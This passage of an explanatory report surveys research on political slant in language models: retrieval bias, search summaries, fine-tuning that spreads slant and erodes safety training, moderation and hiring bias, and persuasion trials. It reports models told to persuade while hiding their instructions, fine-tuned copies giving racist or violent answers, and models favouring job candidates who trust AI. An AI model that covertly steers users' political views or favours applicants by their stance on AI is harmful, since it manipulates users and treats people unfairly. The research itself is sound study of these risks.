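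They used about 17,000 news articles, half from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones. A model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair on the same story and the same aspect of it. On a proposal to raise the minimum wage, the left-leaning question asked whether it was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would unfairly cost people their jobs. The researchers scored the first ten results for each question:

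lean of results = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ 10

The score runs from −1, if all ten articles are from the left, to +1, if all ten are from the right. All five dense retrievers, and an older system that only matches words, returned results slightly closer to the politics of the question. The scores for the two questions in a pair differed by 0.023 to 0.045 on average.

Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2. A gap of 0.025 is therefore equivalent to one such replacement in every eight pairs of questions, and a gap of 0.045 to one in every four or five. In most pairs, a liberal and a conservative would have got results with the same political balance. Real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives, also produced small gaps. For two of the dense retrievers, differences in vocabulary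 could explain those gaps.

The effect could be smaller in a chatbot, which may remove loaded words when it writes its own search query and can draw on articles from both sides. It could also be larger, because the open web isn't split evenly between left and right, and a loaded question may match a partisan blog better than any newspaper article. The tests included OpenAI's embedding model, but nobody outside the company knows how closely ChatGPT's search resembles the tested setup.

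Like memory, this effect moves answers towards the user's side. But it needs no stored information, so it can affect first-time users.

### AI summaries on search pages

AI summaries in search results may reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics. In a 2025 Pew survey that the Algorithms+Elections Project cites, 65% of Americans said they came across such summaries at least sometimes. But researchers have studied the slant of these summaries far less than the slant of chatbots.

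The closest evidence concerns foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers based the questions on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but readers need more caution with the summaries at the top of search results, depending on the product. If a summary repeats a false story from a Russian website because its sources weren't checked, it could repeat claims from an American partisan site for the same reason. The test didn't measure whether summaries favour Democrats or Republicans.

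A search about an election may produce no summary. The news site CyberScoop describes a study that tested election information in two rounds. The first round found written summaries, but in February 2026 Google began to answer election queries in incognito mode with links only. Signed-in users may have seen something different, since incognito mode hides their account from Google. The change covered only election queries, which may not include a search about whether tariffs raise prices.

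## Can products built on a model inherit or acquire a political slant?

Many people depend on a language model without opening a chatbot. For example, a recruiter's software or a forum's filter for abusive posts may run on a language model. These products can inherit the model's political slant, or acquire a new one when a company adapts the model.

### Where slant can enter

The cheapest way to adapt a model, for example to answer a garden centre's customers, is to write a system prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can affect answers on subjects that the company's training examples never mentioned.

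Other products use a model to classify or rank items. A forum might have a model label each new post and hide the abusive ones, and an employer might have one score job applications. Forum members and applicants may never read anything the model writes, but slant would affect them through unequal treatment. For example, a filter might hide insults aimed at Democrats and leave up the same insults aimed at Republicans, and no single decision would reveal the difference.

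### Two hundred questions about economics

The most detailed evidence on fine-tuning comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had Claude write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 technical economics questions. The right-leaning answer on what governments should tax recommends low rates and warns that taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital gains and wealth, partly to reduce inequality. All the answers are in dry academic prose that mentions no parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data.

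The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each version. They then asked the copies and the original about other subjects. A model judge scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), and the shift on a question *p* was:

Δ(*p*) = average score of the fine-tuned model on *p* − average score of the original model on *p*

A negative shift is a move to the right. The table shows the average for some of the subjects they tested.

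| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Leisure and aesthetics | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
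| Hobbies, games and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The average shift in each direction was about 0.20 across the ten broader subjects, which include criminal justice, health and education, and about 0.13 across the eight everyday ones. The original model scored 0.52 on food and drink, so the copy trained on right-leaning economics would score about 0.41 and the copy trained on left-leaning economics about 0.66.

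It is less clear what makes an answer about food right-leaning. The judge was instructed to look for implicit signals, such as the attitude to tradition, even when a question had nothing to do with politics. An answer that prefers a family pot roast to a new vegan restaurant might count as conservative, though few people would call it biased. The figures for everyday questions are therefore good evidence that training on economics changed the model's apparent tastes, but weak evidence that it would give a shopper politically slanted advice.

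Three other models rescored the answers and mostly agreed on the direction of the shift, so it doesn't depend on one judge. In a separate test without a judge, the original model and its trained copies chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions. The original picked the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the copy trained on right-leaning economics 42%, and the left-leaning copy 86%.

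### What the balanced copy reveals

The balanced copy moved slightly to the right on the broader subjects, by 0.05 on average, and hardly at all on everyday ones. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. But the original scored 0.58 on the broader subjects, a little left of the middle, so a simpler reading is that training on answers that weigh both sides may just have moved it towards 0.5.

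In the paper's most alarming results, some of the fine-tuned models gave racist answers to leading questions or defended political violence. The slant of the training text was probably not the only cause. On 85 questions designed to draw out far-right views, the original model scored 0.14 for extremity, where 1 is fully extreme, and the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.40. The balanced copy scored 0.29, so more than half of the increase appeared without one-sided economics. Earlier research cited in the paper found that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which probably explains much of the balanced copy's increase.

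### Is a system prompt safer than fine-tuning?

A company could put a few sample answers in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning. In a test with five of the economics examples, the prompt moved GPT-4.1 nearly as far on new economics questions as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved it by −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 in fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17 and +0.24.

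On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced an average shift of about +0.15, roughly three-quarters of the shift from training. Right-leaning examples produced almost none (−0.01, compared with about −0.20 from training). The paper's claim that training amplifies the effect of a prompt therefore fits the right-leaning data much better than the left-leaning data.

The prompt also told the model to keep the same values "across all topics -- not just economics". The researchers included this line to make the comparison harder for their own claim, and the spread was weaker without it. A normal system prompt has no such line, so a garden centre's sample answers about compost probably have little effect on the model's views on prisons.

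Graham and colleagues suggest that companies put sample answers in a prompt as an inexpensive way to preview what fine-tuning will do. A company that did this would have detected the effect of the left-leaning economics data but not that of the right-leaning data. Ordinary quality checks wouldn't have caught either effect, because all the economics models scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test.

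### How typical are these training sets?

Most companies don't train on academic answers about tax, so the researchers also tried material closer to commercial use. They trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers to 62 business questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank to pay for an acquisition. This shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic economics answers did. Training on about 50 answers in the voice of a human resources (HR) consultant shifted it left 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

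The HR answers are somewhat political, though. Asked about bringing everyone back to the office five days a week, the consultant urges caution because such rules are hardest on carers and disabled staff. Asked why women leave the company at higher rates, the consultant calls it a systemic problem. Many readers would see these as progressive positions, so it is not very surprising that a model trained only on answers like these becomes more progressive in general.

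The same doubt applies to the musical examples. A hundred short answers favoring country music over hip-hop moved GPT-4.1 to the right by about 0.22 on the broader subjects, slightly more than the economics examples did. But the answers express more than a taste in music. One recommends songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children.

Real company data would usually be more varied than the one-sided business sets. The researchers asked Claude for a market-oriented version and a progressive one, so every answer in each version comes from the same point of view. A help desk's records come from many employees and are mostly about passwords and refunds. The balanced version of the business set shifted the model by only 0.01. Mixing the academic sets with an equal number of ordinary questions about programming and everyday tasks halved the average shift from left-leaning economics to +0.10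 and nearly eliminated the one from right-leaning economics (−0.02).

The study's only human-written text was 147 questions and answers from the websites of right-leaning think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, and 92 from left-leaning ones such as the Economic Policy Institute. Although these texts are openly about policy, they shifted the model less than the synthetic economics text did. The shifts were −0.07 for the right-leaning texts and +0.11 for the left-leaning ones on the broader subjects, and averaged about −0.02 and +0.03 on everyday subjects. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that large shifts on everyday subjects may require unusually uniform training data.

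Results are also mixed for a second model, Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google. Left-leaning economics shifted it by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04. But balanced economics moved it even further to the right (−0.06), and scientifically accurate answers about food safety also moved it to the right (−0.03), so the right-leaning content can't be what caused the rightward shift. Only the leftward effect convincingly carries over to this model.

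If a company trains a model on answers from one political viewpoint, the model may well become slanted on other subjects too. Whether users notice depends on what they ask. Few people ask a garden centre's chatbot about prisons, but staff may use an internal assistant for everything from contracts to speeches.

### Political roles in content moderation

Feng and colleagues (2023) traced political leanings from a model's training text into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. Those detectors treated identity groups unequally. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models. They told eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to answer in political roles, such as a Marxist or a supporter of laissez-faire economics, without retraining them.

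To check that the models adopted the roles, the researchers gave them the Political Compass test in 300 set-ups with different wording, languages and answer formats, because a single run of a forced-choice test is unreliable. The larger models adopted the roles thoroughly. On the test's economic scale, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.7 without a role, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

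The same roles had much less effect on moderation. The models judged whether 13,320 posts, half of them hateful, were hate speech against one of ten groups. Political roles and their wording typically moved the probability that a model assigned to "hate speech" by no more than 0.13. Model size and the group targeted mattered more. On average, the models rated a random hateful post as more likely to be hate speech than a random harmless one 69% of the time for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 57% of the time for posts about women, compared with 50% for guessing. For LGBTQ+ targets, the figure rose from 56% with the smallest Gemma model to 74% with the largest.

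The comparison is rough, because changes in probability and changes in ranking accuracy are measured in different units. A shift of 0.13 could also change whether a filter hides a borderline post. The 0.13 is an average over all ten groups, so if a role made a model stricter about abuse of Muslims and more lenient about abuse of Christians, the two effects would partly cancel out.

When given no role, the largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, 60% of those about Christians and 59% of those about women. Its detection rates differed greatly between groups, but the differences don't follow party lines.

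Debevc and colleagues also had the models decide whether each of 30 debate topics was positive or negative about its subject. In this small test, giving the models a strongly political role reduced their accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, or about three topics, whether the role was left-wing, right-wing, libertarian or authoritarian. A centrist role reduced it by about 3 points.

### Abuse aimed at political groups

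None of the ten groups in that study was political. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) included political targets in their study, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They gave models short descriptions of imaginary people, picked the descriptions that produced the most extreme Political Compass scores, and had the models moderate posts in those roles.

The roles barely changed overall accuracy on ordinary hate speech. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 78.0% of the time without a role and 78.3% with one. But the results were very different for 688 Reddit posts that people had labelled as abuse of political groups. The table shows the share that Llama flagged.

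| Target of the abuse | Flagged in a left-wing role | Flagged in a right-wing role |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |

In each political role, Llama caught more abuse aimed at that role's side. Qwen2.5 32B did the same, while a smaller Llama model flagged more of everything in a left-wing role. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong with any of them. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that political roles barely affected the detection of hateful images with text. Both results can be true if the effect is mostly limited to posts about politics.

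These experiments test slant that comes from instructing a model to take an extreme political role. Few moderation teams would tell a filter to take the role of a Marxist, although a platform with open political loyalties could. The political-abuse test had no results for a model without a role, so it can't show whether an ordinary Llama filter protects one party's supporters better than another's. It also didn't include harmless posts about politics, which a strict filter might hide by mistake.

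### Party cues on a CV

Screening job applications may affect people more than hiding a post does. Researchers usually test it by giving a model CVs that differ only in a clue to the applicant's identity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, using 2,484 CVs and clues to gender and ethnicity. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male version. Part of the gap came from descriptions typical of each gender, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

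They didn't vary the applicant's politics, and neither did any of the nine earlier studies in their comparison table. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) did vary politics, in an experiment described in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). They asked early versions of Claude, GPT and Google's Bard whether a CV suited a type of job, and found limited bias by political views and none by race or gender. Companies have long since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current screening software.

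Job candidates' opinions can affect how a model scores them, even when those opinions have nothing to do with the job. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified sceptics. Trust in AI isn't a party position, but the finding makes it plausible that mentioning campaign work for a party could also affect a candidate's score.

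Telling a model to be fair may not make it fair. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used instructions that warned models against bias by race, gender and political orientation. According to Keita and colleagues, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. The remaining bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

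That result runs in the opposite direction from the higher salaries for men. A left lean on a questionnaire can't predict both results, so it is a poor guide to which applicants a model will favour. An employer could test for party bias directly by giving its screening software pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant was treasurer of the College Republicans or the College Democrats.

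### What federal buyers ask for

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

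A December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, explained how to apply the order. Agencies must require vendors to provide at least an acceptable-use policy, a document that describes the system, such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask how the developer trained the model, how it performed in bias tests, and what changes other companies have made to it since. They should generally not demand the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. New contracts must make compliance a condition, and a vendor that doesn't fix a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the product.

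Neither document sets a test or a pass mark, so vendors mostly show compliance by disclosing how their models work. This suits a chatbot that an agency buys directly from its developer, but it is less reliable for a tool that a contractor has fine-tuned, because the developer's model card describes the model before the contractor changed it. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that agencies should ask for tests of the finished product, including on subjects outside the training data.

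The ban on *intentional* slant is also hard to apply to those results. A contractor that trains an HR assistant on progressive advice has chosen a slant in HR, which the order clearly targets. But if the assistant also becomes more progressive about criminal justice, without anyone intending it, the contractor could honestly say it had not built that slant into the model on purpose. The agency would still have a slanted assistant.

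Even a thorough test of a model's written answers could miss a political slant in how it classifies text. Federal agencies, for example, receive thousands of public comments on proposed rules and could use a model to help sort them. The model might mark well-argued comments from one side as irrelevant more often, yet still give neutral answers in a chat window. To detect this slant, an agency would have to give the model matched comments for and against the same rule and compare how it sorted them.

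## Does one conversation with a slanted model change a user's opinions?

Several large trials have found that a single conversation with a language model can change a user's opinions, but in most of them the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. The evidence of an effect is much weaker for models that nobody has told to take a side, which are what ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude usually talk to.

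### Three minutes on four topics

Aldahoul and colleagues tested both situations in one preregistered trial, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 1,523 Americans through the survey company Prolific: 610 Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents. Each person considered one proposal on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes) and then chose "support" or "oppose". For each topic, a computer randomly picked one of six conditions:

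- a three-minute chat with a conservative-leaning model, instructed to argue the conservative side
- the same kind of chat with a conservative-leaning model that had no such instruction
- a chat with a liberal-leaning model, instructed to argue the liberal side
- a chat with a liberal-leaning model that had no such instruction
- a chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to present both sides
- no chat at all

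For each topic, the researchers chose the models whose survey answers leaned furthest to the right or left. For gun control, the conservative group included Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the liberal group included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructed and natural chats used the same models, so only the system prompt differed. Participants saw a chat window and could not tell which condition they were in.

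Across all chats with leaning models, people became 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up on the model's side. This effect came entirely from models instructed to lean, which moved people 10.6 points further than naturally leaning models did. The estimated effect of naturally leaning models was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

The 3.5-point figure is therefore an average of two very different results, and a different mix of chats would have changed it. The researchers ran more natural chats than instructed ones because small effects take more data to detect. They compare the 3.5 points with earlier research on campaign advertising, in which the average advert moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The comparison is fair for models that argue a side, though supporting a policy isn't the same as choosing a candidate. It doesn't apply to a chatbot left to answer naturally.

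### What an odds ratio of 0.98 means

The trial's main results are odds ratios, like the figure of 7.5 for advice on existing policies. Each ratio in the table compares the odds of choosing the conservative answer after one kind of chat with the odds after a balanced chat or no chat.

| Chat | Odds ratio for the conservative answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative model, instructed | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
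| Liberal model, instructed | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Conservative model, natural | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal model, natural | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |

A ratio above 1 is a move to the right and a ratio below 1 is a move to the left, so both kinds of instructed model pulled people towards the side they argued. To combine the two directions, the researchers compared the conservative models with the liberal ones:

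effect of the model's side = odds ratio for conservative models ÷ odds ratio for liberal models

The odds of choosing the conservative answer were about 3.3 times as high among people who talked to an instructed conservative model as among those who talked to an instructed liberal one (2.16 ÷ 0.65). For natural models, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.97 ÷ 0.99), with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. If half of the people who talked to a natural liberal model chose the conservative answer, a ratio of 0.98 would mean that 49.5% of those who talked to a natural conservative model did so.

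This comparison would miss a leftward shift in people's opinions if every natural model caused the same shift, because the effects would cancel out. That could easily happen, since even the relatively conservative models often give survey answers to the left of the median voter's. But the last two rows of the table show that neither natural condition differed noticeably from the baseline, so a large shared shift is unlikely, although the baseline itself includes chats with Claude.

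### How small an effect could the trial have missed?

A trial can fail to detect an effect because there is none or because it had too few participants. To tell these apart, Aldahoul and colleagues had registered the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 for one kind of chat against the baseline. If conservative models raise the odds by a factor of 1.25 and liberal ones lower them by the same factor, the odds ratio between them is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. The upper end of the interval for natural chats is 1.17, so the trial is evidence against an effect of that size.

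The threshold was fairly high, though. Judging by how the trial's other odds ratios convert into percentage points, 1.56 corresponds to roughly 4 points, and the interval for natural chats runs from about −1.7 to +1.4 points. The average advert in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points, which falls within that interval, so the trial can't rule out that a natural chat persuades about as well as a campaign advert. It does show that a natural chat persuades far less than an instructed one.

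The researchers also stopped before reaching their maximum of 2,000 participants. They recruited in waves of 500, and their plan let them stop early only for *futility*, meaning that the effect of natural chats had less than a 20% chance of becoming significant by the end, given the trend so far. At the 1,500-person check, that chance was practically zero.

A futility rule can't cause the false positives that can come from stopping a trial as soon as a result looks significant. It can end a trial before a real effect becomes visible, but that is very unlikely here. For the final result to reach significance, the remaining 477 people would have had to show an odds ratio of about 2, after the first 1,523 had shown 0.98. Their data would also have narrowed the interval by only about an eighth.

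In 391 of the chats, the participant typed nothing during the three minutes. The main analysis includes these chats because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. Without them, the odds ratio for natural chats was 1.02, still close to 1, which would mean no effect.

### Was there any slant to react to?

People may have ignored the slant in the natural chats, or there may have been very little of it. The trial can't fully separate these explanations. The researchers selected models by their survey answers, which are a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation. The chat window also suggested requests such as explaining the proposal, listing pros and cons, or saying who supports and opposes it, and a list of pros and cons is rarely very one-sided. As a check, the researchers counted how often a conversation ended on the model's assigned side. This happened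 60% of the time with instructions and 50% without them. Since there were only two sides, 50% is the rate expected by chance.

This matters less than it may seem for a typical user, because the trial measured the effect of whatever slant the model naturally produces, which is what such a user gets. But the result doesn't show that slanted answers are harmless. When researchers replayed real political questions, between a fifth and a third of the answers leaned one way or the other. If a quarter of natural chats were slanted and each of those moved people by 4 points, the average over all chats would be 1 point, too small for this trial to detect.

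### Hidden instructions and a mayor's budget

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the biased versions by adding a hidden instruction to take a particular side on the topic to everything the participant typed. On the Political Compass questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, while the liberal version always took one.

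In one task, participants gave their opinion on little-known subjects before and after a chat. The subjects included the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law that liberals tend to support, and covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve and which conservatives tend to support. Participants mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking for an explanation of the subject.

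On the conservative subjects, the liberal version of the model lowered support among both Democrats and Republicans compared with the neutral version, while the conservative version raised it among Democrats. The conservative version didn't clearly raise support among Republicans, perhaps because their support was already high. On the liberal subjects, the conservative version moved members of both parties to the right, but the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one.

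That last result occurred because the neutral version had already moved participants from both parties towards the liberal position. This is relevant to uninstructed slant because the shift could be an effect of GPT-3.5's own lean, though it could also come from learning that an obscure law protects wildlife. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that read a balanced account from another source.

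The budget task produced changes that are easier to picture. Participants played a city mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first draft, discussed it with the model and then made a final decision. The average changes, in percentage points of the whole budget, were:

| | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
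|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both cases, people moved about $8 of every $100 towards the other party's usual priorities. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion of the budget, compared with about 6% in the other task. The city was imaginary, so none of them had strong reasons to defend its welfare budget, and they might be harder to persuade about a real one.

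Aldahoul and colleagues predicted that people in their larger trial would change their opinions equally whichever party the model argued against. Instead, opinions changed about 6 points less on average when the model argued against a person's own party. The result also contradicted an earlier pilot, so it needs repeating, but it is some evidence against the idea that models instructed to take a side persuade opponents as easily as allies.

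### Does it help to notice the bias?

Just over half of the people who talked to a biased model in Fisher and colleagues' experiment noticed the bias, but their opinions seemed to change as much as those of people who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, and the researchers suggest that education about AI could protect users.

The evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a biased model is thin. One result was significant, for Democrats on the conservative subjects, and two in the budget task came close. AI knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, so people who had it may have differed in other ways. According to the paper, the researchers also controlled for AI knowledge, but that tests whether knowledgeable people's opinions changed differently overall, not whether a biased model moved them less. The result for noticing bias has the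 same weakness, and about 100 people noticed, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

In the larger trial, the effect did not detectably depend on people's familiarity with language models, their trust in them, their interest in politics or the number of news sources they used. If familiarity with the models gives any protection, it is probably weak.

One reason may be that the bias looked ordinary. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget chats and found no significant difference between the biased and neutral versions. The subject matter did differ, as safety came up more in the conservative version and fairness more in the liberal one. A participant could notice the chatbot's emphasis on veterans and still find its point about them convincing.

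### Models built to persuade

The largest effects come from models that researchers have set up to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with either a person or a model. In the first three, the person or model tried to persuade participants of positions on British policy. The models moved agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, while champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance moved it by about 8.

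The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

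These results are a good guide to what a campaign could achieve if it got people to talk to its chatbot, but a poor one to what happens when someone asks ChatGPT about a tax proposal. The researchers assigned both the issue and the side the model argued. They told the models to persuade by supplying information, so nearly every fact supported one conclusion, whereas the facts in a balanced answer support both sides. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

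Chatbots also moved voters, though by less, in a study by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 participants talked for about six minutes to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a scale of preference, which doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched sides. The Spokesman-Review reports that the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and that they had instructed the chatbots to win support for a candidate, so the study, like the British trials, measures the effect of instructed slant.

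### Models told to have an opinion

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the study most often cited as evidence that a model can sway voters without being told to. A few weeks before Joe Biden left the 2024 race, 695 registered American voters discussed him and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the two candidates according to how they leaned. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Relative to a control group of 240 people who wrote down their own thoughts on politics instead, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

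The researchers' system prompt told the models to keep the discussion on a subjective comparison of the two candidates, to include "your own subjective thoughts" in every reply, and to hide this instruction from the participant. Few real users would get such replies from a chatbot without asking for them. The models supported Biden without being told to, but the researchers made sure that they took a side, so the experiment falls between the two cases that Aldahoul and colleagues compared.

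The study is still useful because it shows that if a product encourages a model to share opinions, as a companion app or a chatbot with a lively personality might, the model's lean can reach voters even if nobody chose that lean. Among voters who started out undecided, those who got more strongly pro-Biden replies moved further towards Biden, as one would expect if the slant caused the change.

Participants weren't randomly assigned to chat or write, which weakens the comparison with the control group. The chats took place in mid-May and on 21 June 2024, while most of the control group took part on 6 and 7 June. Measuring each person's opinions before and after in the same session reduces this problem. But writing down one's own views might also make them firmer, which could exaggerate the difference between the groups.

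The study's most striking result, the growth of Biden's lead among participants from 0.7% to 4.6%, also came from few people. About 13 of the 312 Trump supporters stopped favouring Trump, and about 16 of the 66 undecided voters moved to Biden. An undecided voter who moved from 50 points to 51 counts as a Biden voter, so the average shift of about 2 points is a better guide to how much opinions changed.

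### Two pieces of history

A more convincing counterexample involves no conversation. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the history experiment mentioned under homework help. The 1,912 American participants read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to write as a historian and teacher or to take a liberal or conservative view.

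Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), their answers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after its deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 after its deliberately conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a liberal view.

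This is the best evidence here that uninstructed slant can move opinions, but both events were left-wing protests, so any sympathetic account would tend to move readers to the left. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also framed other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests, but they didn't test whether those summaries changed anyone's mind. The comparison also measures the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. And the effect of the default summaries was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

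A shift of 0.1 on a scale four points long is 2.5% of its length, close to the roughly 2 points out of 100 in *Hidden Persuaders*. The scales aren't equivalent, but both studies suggest that opinions move only slightly. A support-or-oppose question like the one in Aldahoul and colleagues' trial would miss many such movements, because someone who goes from strongly opposing a tax to mildly opposing it still answers "oppose". The null result and the two small positive ones may therefore be compatible. If a natural answer changes opinions at all, the average change is probably a point or two out of 100, compared with about 10 for a model that argues a side.

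### People with questions of their own

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to consider a subject they hadn't chosen. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that voters who consult models about politics may be the most easily swayed. Someone who asks a chatbot about two candidates for county judge on the evening before an election probably hasn't decided, trusts the chatbot enough to ask and will act on the answer within hours. None of this applies to a participant with a firm view on gun control. If so, the trials underestimate the effect on people who choose to ask models about politics.

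There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect outside experiments. People who raise politics without prompting may be more interested in it and have firmer views. They can ignore the answer, ask a sceptical question or look elsewhere, whereas a paid participant has to stay until the timer runs out. People can also be unusually easy to influence on assigned topics they have never thought about, such as the Lacey Act. The largest trial of natural chats found no clear difference by political interest, but this doesn't settle the matter, because interest in politics isn't the same as wanting an answer to a particular question.

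Most of these experiments measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, which probably makes the effects look more important than they are. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. That was still detectable, so it is unlikely that people had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a natural effect of 1 point that shrank by the same proportion would fall to about 0.15. A voter who asks just before an election is again the exception, since the effect has no time to fade.

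None of these experiments let people decide whether to consult a chatbot and what to ask it, and then randomly varied the slant among those who chose to ask. A trial designed this way could test the argument about self-chosen questions.

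## Does slant that users do not notice change their opinions over time?

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a payslip isn't expecting a political argument, and may not notice if one sentence of the answer favours a tax cut. One such sentence probably changes very little, but a person who uses the same chatbot for years could read hundreds of them. Together, they might shift that person's opinions more than one open argument would, because the person never had a reason to resist. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

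An eight-week trial in 2026 found that hidden arguments in everyday conversations hardly changed opinions. Experiments with biased writing suggestions found much larger effects, but they measured opinions soon after people finished writing.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

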